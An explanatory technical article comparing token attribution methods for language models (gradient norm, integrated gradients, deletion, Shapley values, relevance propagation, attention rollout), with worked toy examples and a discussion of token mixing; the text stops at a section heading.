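# Do attribution methods for language models point at the token that caused the output?

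## What does a token attribution method measure?

Token attribution methods explain one output of a language model by estimating how much each piece of the input text contributed to it. A method takes the text, the model and that output, and returns a number for each piece. Researchers also call these numbers saliency scores and usually display them as coloured highlights. Developers use them for debugging, for instance to check whether a film review classifier depends on actors' names.

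Several attribution methods are in common use. They use different formulas and can identify different words as most important for the same model and sentence. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a token's place in the sequence is its position. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to a running sum at each position, which starts as the token's embedding. This sum is called the residual stream.

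A layer contains a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time, and an attention block, which carries information from one position to another. An attention block has several heads. In each head the amount that position $i$ takes from position $j$ depends on an attention weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head computes from the residual stream at the two positions, and $d$ is their dimension. The formula is a softmax, which turns arbitrary numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The head then transforms the residual stream vectors at the positions $j$, averages them with these weights and adds the result to position $i$. The sum runs only over $m \le i$ because decoders, which write text token by token, have a causal mask that lets each position receive information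 only from itself and earlier positions. Encoders such as BERT, an older Google model often used to classify text, have no such mask.

After the last layer, a decoder converts the vector at the final position into one number for each entry in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a second softmax turns them into a probability for each possible next token.

An attribution method explains a single number, the target, written $f$ below. For example, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the opening "the key to the cabinets". The next verb must agree with the singular "key", although the plural "cabinets" is closer. The target could be the logit of "is", the probability of "is", or the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".

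### The standard formulas

The scores that take the least compute come from the gradient, the list of rates at which the target changes as each number in a token's embedding $x_i$ changes slightly. The gradient's length as a vector is the gradient norm, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$. One run of the model (a forward pass) and one backward pass give the score for every token at once. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed an example on a workstation graphics card at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. They also prove that the norm measures the largest shift in the target that a tiny nudge of fixed length to that embedding could cause. The nudge may point in any direction, including directions in which no real word lies. The score is never negative, so it cannot separate a token that supports the output from one that opposes it.

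Gradient times input restores the sign. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adds up the products to get the score $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$. In a linear model, this score equals the drop in the target when zeros replace the embedding. Language models are not linear, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable function on which the method fails. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is zero too, although only $x$ could have produced the output.

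Their remedy, integrated gradients, requires a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for missing information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For the function above, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough to approximate the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

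Deletion does not need gradients. It removes token $i$, runs the model again, and records the drop in the target, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. This takes one extra forward pass per token, which adds up on long inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats deletion as the reference that methods needing less computation should approximate. There is a good reason for this, since deletion is an intervention, a change that someone makes to the input or to the model's internal state in order to observe the effect. From here on, a cause is a token whose replacement, under a stated intervention, changes the target. Deletion is a rather crude intervention, though, because it can leave strings such as "the to the cabinets", which is not English, and part of the measured effect may be the model's response to a broken sentence. Many researchers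 therefore put a mask token or an "unknown word" token in the gap, which keeps the other positions in place but is hardly natural text either.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, extend deletion to groups. They average the effect of adding token $i$ over every subset $S$ of the other tokens:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

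An input of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets to evaluate, over a million for a sentence of twenty tokens, so in practice people evaluate only a sample. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a weighted linear regression on inputs with random subsets of tokens masked can recover the Shapley values. This method is similar to LIME, an earlier method that also masks random subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs, but chooses its weights by rule of thumb. Even so, *AtMan* (2023) estimated that both approaches require several hundred thousand forward passes and judged them impractical for large language models.

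Shapley values are complete too, meaning that they sum to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with everything absent. Completeness alone does not determine the attributions, however. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, compare the two methods on $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each input one half. Each method has a uniqueness theorem, but the theorems start from different axioms, and the paper calls a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Interventions do not settle the choice unless one specifies the intervention, because lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 2 leaves the output unchanged, while lowering it to 0 reduces the output to zero.

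Relevance propagation works backwards from the value of the target. It hands that value down layer by layer, so that the shares in each layer add up to the same total. In a linear layer a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it to its inputs in proportion to what they fed in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_k x_k w_{kj}\right)}\, R_j$$

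The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The nonlinear parts of a Transformer are harder to handle, because researchers have to choose a rule for distributing relevance through them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so that no relevance flows through them. AttnLRP, a later variant, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that both variants can be computed as gradient times input on a model with a modified backward pass, so each still takes one forward and one backward pass.

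Under the equal split, the relevance scores for a product depend on where the brackets go, although the function is the same. You et al. demonstrate this on $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4. The table gives their figures for deletion and relevance propagation. The other rows follow from the formulas above, with zero as the baseline.

| Method | Score of $x_1 = 2$ | Score of $x_2 = 3$ | Score of $x_3 = 4$ | Cost for $n$ tokens |
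|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 forward, 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1 forward, 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | typically 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Deletion (set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 | $n + 1$ forward passes |
| Shapley values | 8 | 8 | 8 | $2^n$ forward passes, fewer with sampling |
| Relevance, $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1 forward, 1 backward pass |
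| Relevance, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 forward, 1 backward pass |

The gradient norm ranks the smallest factor highest, because the other two multiply any small change in it by 12. This ranking correctly describes how sensitive the product is to each factor, but it would be a strange answer to the question of which factor produced the 24.

Attention rollout is missing from the table because it needs attention weights, and the product has none. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it as a repair for the habit of reading a single layer's attention weights as importance. They average each layer's attention matrix $W$ over its heads, mix in the identity matrix $I$ to represent what the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and multiply the results from the first layer to the last:

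$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)} \tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Attention rollout needs no backward pass. On a small six-layer encoder trained to predict the number of a verb, the rank correlation with a masking test rose from 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention to 0.71 for rollout. On a compact version of BERT trained for sentiment, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. As You and colleagues point out, rollout omits the feed-forward blocks and the vectors that the attention weights multiply. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of propagation through attention only, not of exactly how the hidden states evolve. *AtMan* notes that rollout also disregards the output distribution, so after "the key to the cabinets" it would highlight the same tokens for "is" as for "are". In decoders, it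 also favours early tokens.

### Choices that change the ranking

After picking a method, the user still has to choose several settings, which can matter as much as the method. The first is the target, the number that the attribution explains. Liu and colleagues ran an example on Llama-3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The gradient norm highlighted the token "Columbia" when the target was the logit of "liberal", and "the South" when the target was the logit of "conservative". Neither highlight is mistaken, since they explain different logits.

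Explaining a logit rather than its probability can change how some attribution methods rank tokens. In a two-class classifier, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times a factor common to all tokens, so both give the same ranking at any single point. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the factor varies along that path, so the ranking can change. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) observed this pattern in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, where they planted tokens that determined the label in the training data and counted how often each method ranked those tokens highest. Switching from logits to probabilities affected integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods. Language models add a further complication, because the probability of "is" also falls when the logit of any other token in the vocabulary rises.

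The method used to reduce a gradient's hundreds of components to one score had a larger effect. The norm counts every component as positive, while a signed sum or mean lets positive and negative components cancel, so a token with a steep gradient can score near zero. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT on SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They found that the norm ranked a single planted token first in 99% of cases, compared with about 42% for the mean of the same gradients.

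They recommended the norm for BERT on that evidence, but the recommendation has not generalized well. Arras and colleagues tested whether the grammatical subject of a verb was among the two highest-scoring tokens when the target was a difference between two logits. The gradient norm succeeded 78% of the time on BERT-base, where chance was 8%, but only 28% of the time on Llama-3.2 1B, where chance was 24%. Yet Liu and colleagues report that on the same Llama model, zeroing the tokens with the highest gradient norm hurt the prediction of a passage's last word about five times as much as zeroing random tokens. Besides using different tasks, the first study judged the method by which word should matter grammatically, while the second measured how the model responded to an intervention. A method can do well on the second test and still fail the first.

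Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes list zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as candidates. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector for text but conceded that it doesn't correspond to a valid input. In the SST2 experiments of Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients on BERT logits found a single planted token 29% of the time with a zero baseline, 71% with a mask baseline and 79% with a padding baseline. When the label depended on the order of two planted tokens, the padding baseline dropped to 14% and the mask baseline stayed at 71%. A developer who had tuned the baseline on the single-token case would have chosen the wrong one for the two-token case, and real data usually has no planted token to tune on.

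Finally, language models process tokens, which may be only parts of words. If a tokenizer splits "cabinets" in two, someone must combine the two scores to get one for the word. Arras and colleagues note that the sum of absolute values and the squared Euclidean norm can be summed over the parts of a word because they are additive. But summing unsigned scores favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, while summing signed scores allows the scores within a word to cancel out. Taking the maximum avoids both problems but gives up completeness.

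### One word, four scores

Bastings and colleagues open with an example in which attribution methods disagree sharply about the same token. A BERT classifier judges the sentiment of an SST2 sentence that contains the token "eastwood". Gradient norm gives "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME both give it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it somewhere in the middle.

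This can happen without a bug. The classifier may be very sensitive to small shifts in the embedding of "eastwood" even if the name itself adds nothing to the predicted label or counts against it. LIME measures the average effect of masking the name across many partly masked versions of the sentence. But a developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with certain labels wants to know whether a different name would have changed this label, and the four highlights support opposite conclusions. It is therefore unclear which of these scores, if any, identifies the token that caused the output.

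## When is a highlighted neighbour an error?

Suppose a long prompt contains the line 'the password is "Yin"' and ends by asking for the password. The model answers "Yin", and an attribution method gives its highest score to "is", two tokens before the name. This may not be an error, because the words before "Yin" mark it as a password, and without them the model might never have picked that name out of the prompt. A reader should look at the name to learn why the answer was "Yin" and not "Lee", but has good reason to look at "password is" to learn how the model found the name.

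### A cause needs an intervention and a target

If the target is the logit of "Yin", deleting "Yin" from the prompt should lower it, and deleting "is" may lower it too, because the line no longer states a password properly. The result is different when each word is replaced with another of the same kind. A model that uses the prompt answers "Lee" when "Lee" replaces "Yin", but most likely still answers "Yin" when "was" replaces "is". Both words can therefore be causes under deletion, but only the name is a cause under this replacement, and no further fact about the model decides which word is the true cause.

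Deciding what counts as "the same kind" of word also takes some judgement. "Isn't" is a verb form like "is", but substituting it could well change the answer. Useful replacements keep a word's role in the sentence and change its content, but a word like "is" has little content beyond its role, so there is very little to change.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarize the feature's influence. They trace the logic of removal to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. For text, there are many ways to construct the second case. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces each source token under study with the embedding of the end-of-sequence token and measures the score of a fixed stretch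 of the response. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) uses padding tokens as replacements. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but allows any token in the vocabulary to fill it.

Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove a feature consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average over the values it could take, given all the other features. In the password line, this would come close to replacing each token with another of the same kind. It would mostly replace "is" with words such as "was", which barely affect the answer, and "Yin" with other passwords.

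A nearby token can also be a cause, in the sense that replacing it changes the output, even when it is not the answer. Researchers often study sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, across 500 prompts of this type, adding random noise to the embedding of the second "John" cut the average probability of the correct name from 0.481 to 0.129. The repetition of "John" helps the model rule him out, so a highlight on the second "John" is correct. Noise is a blunt intervention, and the paper compares it with swapping in a token of the same kind, which produces another ordinary prompt. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also describes replacing the second occurrence of a repeated name with a third name, but cautions that this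 edit tests only whether the output is sensitive to the repetition, not where or how the model uses it.

Different interventions can give similar results. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared four interventions on single steps of a model's written reasoning, including removal and paraphrase, and found that their outcomes were highly correlated. But in the vast majority of cases no intervention had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that deletion and replacement agree on steps that do matter.

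### Two tokens, worked in full

A small artificial model makes the disagreement exact. Give each token a one-number embedding. The answer token $c$ is 1 for "Yin", $-1$ for "Lee" and 0 if the name is missing. Its neighbour $n$ is 1 for "is" or a synonym and 0 if the word is missing. The target $f$ is the logit of "Yin" minus the logit of "Lee":

$$f(c, n) = c \cdot \sigma(4(n - 1)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

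The name determines which answer the model makes more likely, and the neighbour controls the size of that effect. In the actual input $c = n = 1$, so the sigmoid $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and $f = 0.5$. Without the neighbour, the sigmoid drops to $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$, and the name has almost no effect on the output.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding embedding. The slope in $c$ is the sigmoid, 0.5. The slope in $n$ is $4c\,\sigma(1 - \sigma) = 4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$. Both embeddings equal 1, so the scores are 0.50 for the name and 1.00 for the neighbour. The neighbour scores higher because the sigmoid is steepest at this input.

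Integrated gradients with a zero baseline raises both inputs together, $c = n = \alpha$, from 0 to 1. The score of the name is the average of the sigmoid along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 \sigma(4(\alpha - 1))\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\ln 2 - \ln(1 + e^{-4})\big] = 0.169$$

By completeness, the attributions sum to 0.5, so the neighbour receives the remaining 0.331. The sigmoid is close to zero for much of the path, so the name receives little attribution there.

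Shapley values and deletion need only four outputs, $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(1,0) = 0.018$, $f(0,1) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 0.5$. Adding the name raises the target by 0.018 if the neighbour is absent and by 0.5 if it is present, so the name's Shapley value is the average, 0.259. Adding the neighbour raises the target by 0 without the name and by 0.482 with it, so the neighbour's Shapley value is 0.241. Deletion measures only the drop from the full input when a token is removed, so it gives the name $0.5 - 0 = 0.50$ and the neighbour $0.5 - 0.018 = 0.482$.

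Finally, we can replace each token with one of the same kind. Replacing "Yin" with "Lee" sets $c = -1$ and lowers the target by 1.0, from 0.5 to $-0.5$. Replacing "is" with a synonym keeps $n = 1$, so the target doesn't change.

| Method | Name $c$ | Neighbour $n$ | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.50 | 1.00 | slope at the actual input, scaled by the embedding |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.169 | 0.331 | share of the gain as both tokens fade in together |
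| Shapley values | 0.259 | 0.241 | average gain from adding the token, over both orders |
| Deletion | 0.50 | 0.482 | loss when only this token goes missing |
| Same-kind replacement | 1.00 | 0 | change when the content differs and the role stays |

Two methods rank the neighbour first, two rank the name first by a small margin, and replacement gives the neighbour a score of 0, even though all the arithmetic is correct. Much of the disagreement comes from the zero baseline. If integrated gradients starts from the "Lee" sentence instead, at $c = -1$ and $n = 1$, the neighbour's value doesn't change, so it scores 0. The name's value changes by 2 at a constant slope of 0.5, so it scores 1.0. With this baseline, integrated gradients exactly matches the effect of replacement.

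However, replacement is not always better than deletion. If the question is whether the model would still have used the name without an announcement, the deletion score of 0.482 is informative and the replacement score of 0 is misleading. A highlight on the neighbour is an error when someone reads it as a claim about which password the model would give. The rest of the discussion uses "displacement" to mean importance that a method assigns to a token other than the cause, under a stated intervention and target.

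### Faithful to which intervention?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. Nearly anyone would highlight "Yin" in the password line, so a method that does the same is plausible. But if the model had memorized "Yin" in training and ignored the prompt, replacing the name in the prompt would not change the output, and the highlight would be wrong.

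For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-made labels. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, even though its highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Tests based on grammar illustrate the difficulty, such as the subject-verb agreement test in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021). A method passes if its highest score on the words that determine the correct form exceeds its highest score on distracting words. The paper acknowledges that a prediction can depend on several kinds of agreement at once, so a high score outside the expected words may be accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still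 describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted degrees of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies and someone can always find a counterexample. A recent definition supplies both a degree and an explicit intervention. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ and a tolerance $\xi$. It has two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance:

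$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of output $y$, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the scores alone imply. Validity means that training prepared the model for the altered inputs, either by including them or by explicit regularization.

In the two-token model, the family consists of deleting the name, the neighbour or both. The predicted drop for each deletion is the sum of the deleted tokens' scores.

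| Deleted | Observed drop | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.169 | 0.259 | 0.500 |
| Neighbour | 0.482 | 1.000 | 0.331 | 0.241 | 0.482 |
| Both | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.982 |

Deletion scores predict the single deletions perfectly, by construction, but miss the joint one by 0.482. Integrated gradients and Shapley values predict the joint deletion exactly but miss both single ones. Over the whole family of deletions, Shapley values require the smallest tolerance of the four, 0.241. No pair of scores could satisfy a tolerance below 0.161, because the two effects overlap and a sum of scores cannot represent the overlap. Jacovi and Goldberg noted that tests of highlights usually assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that can fail with only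 two tokens.

Most decoders never train on text with gaps, so their deletion scores can satisfy agreement and still fail validity. Because deletion can take a model outside familiar text, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) tests methods with fluent rewrites instead. Madsen and colleagues changed the model. Their Steerling-8B learns from partly masked text, where a mask token marks missing information. This makes its response to a mask more trustworthy, but the person looking at the highlight may have wanted to know how the model would respond to a different name, not to a missing one.

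### Why this token and not that one?

The choice of which output to explain matters as much as the choice of intervention. When a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", the prediction combines several choices, including the verb's form and its meaning. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, observed that attribution scores for the predicted token alone are usually highest on the token just before it, here "from". Highlighting "from" is reasonable because it rules out verbs without "-ing", but it does not explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than another verb that fits equally well.

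Their solution is to name an alternative, the foil, and explain the difference between the two outputs. For gradient times input, with $y_t$ the predicted token and $y_f$ the foil, the contrastive score is

$$S^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) \cdot x_i$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" becomes the evidence for "barking". With "walking" as the foil, the evidence is "stop".

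In the two-token model, the target was already a difference between two logits. Suppose that the neighbour also adds $2n$ to the logit of every name, because "is" signals that a name will follow. For the logit of "Yin" alone, gradient times input then gives 0.50 to the name and 3.00 to the neighbour. Using "Lee" as the foil cancels the shared $2n$, and the scores return to 0.50 and 1.00. The neighbour still scores higher because its effect on the strength of the name does not cancel, so contrast corrects only one of the two sources of displacement.

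Changing the foil can reverse which token is the stronger cause under deletion. With "Lee" as the foil, deleting the name lowers the logit difference by 0.50 and deleting the neighbour lowers it by 0.482, so the name is the stronger cause. If the foil is instead "the", with a logit fixed at 0, deleting the name still lowers the difference by 0.50, but deleting the neighbour lowers it by 2.482. The neighbour is therefore the stronger cause of the model's preference for "Yin" over "the".

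Yin and Neubig tested their contrastive scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct form. They averaged the reciprocal of that word's rank across explanations, so a score of 1 means it always ranked first. On GPT-2, making the scores contrastive raised this average from 0.58 to 0.64 for gradient times input and from 0.61 to 0.65 for deletion. Random scores reached 0.58 because the sentences are short. The gain tended to grow with the distance between the known word and the prediction, though the opposite held for deletion on GPT-Neo. In a study with ten graduate students, participants correctly predicted GPT-2's choice between two words 65.6% of the time with contrastive gradient times input, 64.0% with the ordinary version and 61.4% with no explanation. The gains are modest, and the ranking test measured agreement with linguistic expectation,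 which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to real failures, using wrong answers by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. They used relevance propagation to explain the logit of the first wrong token minus that of a better token, the foil. They accepted a foil only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path and the logit difference was above 1. Most failures had no pair that met these conditions. Usable pairs were found for 17.0% of the failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, 40.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and about 20% on each of the other two.

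Within those pairs, the researchers could often find an interpretable pattern in the scores, though many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one example, a prompt forbade commas and the smallest model wrote one anyway. The word "commas" received no score against the error in that model, but it did in a larger one. Tan and colleagues class this as underweighting a relevant token, the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. "Relevant" here means relevant to a correct answer. If the small model ignored the word, replacing it would not change the output. The word would then not have caused the comma, and a faithful method should give it no score.

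Sometimes no single foil suits the question. When a phrase has many acceptable translations, the choice of one output token is close to arbitrary. Liu and colleagues therefore also offer a target based on the whole probability distribution over next tokens. When Llama-3.2 3B translated Dante, attribution with this target traced "world" to the Italian "mondo", but traced a phrase without a literal equivalent to several source words.

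Logit differences also have a practical advantage over probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that most effects of interventions on a model's internal states add roughly linearly in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere.

### Measuring the distance

Once we have fixed the target and the intervention, and used the intervention to identify a cause at position $p$, we can easily measure displacement by comparing $p$ with $\hat{p}$, the position with the highest score.

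The strictest measure is the exact hit, also called the pointing game, which counts how often $\hat{p} = p$. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) used it to check whether the subject of a sentence received the highest relevance for the verb. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) applied it to an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. The subject received the highest relevance in 65% of the simplest sentences, but in only 16% of those where a relative clause with its own subject separated it from the verb. Both studies chose the subject on grammatical grounds, so a miss could mean that the method displaced the score or that the model relied on another word. An intervention on the subject would have distinguished these cases.

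An exact hit treats a miss by one token like a miss by fifty. A more lenient measure accepts any highlight within $k$ tokens of the cause, $|\hat{p} - p| \le k$. It means little without a chance level. If the highlight fell at random on one of $N$ tokens, the probability of such a hit would be

$$\frac{\min(N, p + k) - \max(1, p - k) + 1}{N}$$

Suppose the tokenizer splits the password line into six tokens, with "Yin" fifth and a quotation mark on either side. At $k = 2$, a random highlight has a 4 in 6 chance (67%) of counting as a hit, so a highlight on "is" counts as a hit but is almost no evidence that the method works. In the middle of a 600-token prompt, the chance is 5 in 600, under 1%, and the same highlight would be strong evidence that the method had found the right region. Random positions are a lenient comparison for methods that favour the start or end of a text. A stricter comparison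 pairs the highlight from each prompt with the position of the cause in another prompt of the same length, to measure how many hits come from that preference alone.

The signed distance, $d = \hat{p} - p$, also records the direction of the miss. For a highlight on "is", it is $-2$. Under a decoder's causal mask, only tokens after the cause can hold a copy of it, so a negative distance rules out copying as the explanation but is compatible with a framing word like "is". Large misses in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average near zero, so the full distribution is more informative.

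All three measures use only the top score. In the two-token model with same-kind replacement as the intervention, gradient times input and integrated gradients both miss, with $d = 1$ or $d = -1$ depending on which side of the name the neighbour is on. Shapley values count as an exact hit, although the name scores only 0.259 against the neighbour's 0.241. The hit ratio, which is the share of total attribution on tokens chosen in advance, would show how narrow that hit was.

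## How does credit pass from the cause to other tokens?

Attention copies information from one position into the internal state of another, which researchers call token mixing. By the later layers, the vector at the closing quotation mark in 'the password is "Yin"' may contain much information about the name before it. This can mislead methods that take scores at hidden positions, such as attention weights in a late layer, because they credit whichever token sits at that position, in this case the quotation mark. A gradient taken at the input embeddings runs back through every mixing step, so whatever the model copied from "Yin" to the quotation mark still counts towards "Yin".

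A model with two layers shows the difference in numbers. Let the name have the embedding $c = 1$ and the quotation mark the embedding $q = 0.1$. In the first layer, the name's position keeps its own content, while the quotation mark's position mixes half of its own embedding with half of the name's. In the second layer, the answer position takes 0.1 of the name's position and 0.9 of the quotation mark's. Leaving aside what the answer position itself adds, the target is

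$$f = 0.1\,c + 0.9\,(0.5\,q + 0.5\,c) = 0.55\,c + 0.45\,q = 0.595$$

| Score | Name | Quotation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in the last layer | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times hidden state after layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.495 |
| Attention rollout | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gradient times input at the embeddings | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| Drop in the target when zero replaces the embedding | 0.55 | 0.045 |

Both scores computed after the first layer give the quotation mark the most credit, although removing it barely changes the output. Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through both layers, ranks the name first by only a small margin. This is because the weights measure what fraction of each vector is used but not how large the vector is, and the quotation mark's own vector is small. Gradient times input gives each token's exact contribution because this model is linear.

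Reading scores at hidden positions can move credit from the cause to other tokens. In a decoder, the causal mask limits this to later tokens, but in an encoder the credit can move in either direction. When gradient times input picks a neighbour of the cause, copying alone can't be the reason. Real models are not linear, and a gradient can be tiny even where the output depends heavily on a token, for instance when an attention softmax is saturated.

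### How much of a token stays in its own position?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured token mixing in BERT. They took the gradient of each hidden state with respect to every input embedding. The share of token $i$ in the hidden state $e^l_j$, at position $j$ after layer $l$, is the length of its gradient divided by the total over all tokens:

$$c^l_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e^l_j / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e^l_j / \partial x_k \rVert_2}$$

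Across 408 sentence pairs, a token's median share in the hidden state at its own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. The pairs averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would have given each token less than 2%. In the first three layers, every token was the largest contributor to its own position. In the sixth layer, 18% of tokens were not, and in the last two layers, 30% were not. Someone who treats a score from the last two layers as a score for the token at that position would therefore name the wrong main contributor about 30% of the time.

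The closest neighbours contributed the most in every layer, although the share from tokens more than ten positions away grew in later layers. In BERT, scores read at hidden positions would therefore often fall on tokens near the cause, before or after it.

A hidden state can still identify a token whose gradient share is small. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from the last layer's hidden states back to the input embeddings, then looked for the nearest embedding in the same text. This recovered the right token 93% of the time. The gradient share measures how sensitive a hidden state is to small changes in each token, and a hidden state can be sensitive to many tokens while still identifying one of them.

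Other measures show much less mixing. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Kobayashi and colleagues that compared the lengths of the vectors summed inside an attention block. What a position carried forward from the previous layer greatly outweighed what it took from other positions. Light mixing in each layer can still add up, since a position that kept 83% of its own content in each of twelve layers would end with about 11%. But the gradient share falls to 30.6% after a single layer, so the two measures also differ for individual layers. One reason may be that the gradient share covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward block.

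Another weakness of attention weights is that a high weight on a token doesn't prove that the model used anything from it. Brunner and colleagues showed mathematically that when a text has more tokens than the dimension of the vectors that a head combines, many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output, because some of those vectors are weighted sums of the others. That dimension is 64 in BERT, so in a text of 128 tokens the weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the output. When the researchers subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect, a peak of attention on BERT's separator token in the middle layers disappeared.

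Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial comparison for decoders in *ADAG*. They sampled 128 feed-forward neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the web texts that activated each neuron most strongly, and used relevance propagation to attribute the activation to input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Deeper neurons depended increasingly on tokens farther back. If the same holds for whole hidden states, reading scores at late positions in a decoder could move credit far from the cause, and searching within a few tokens of the highlight would then miss it.

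### Better weights for each layer

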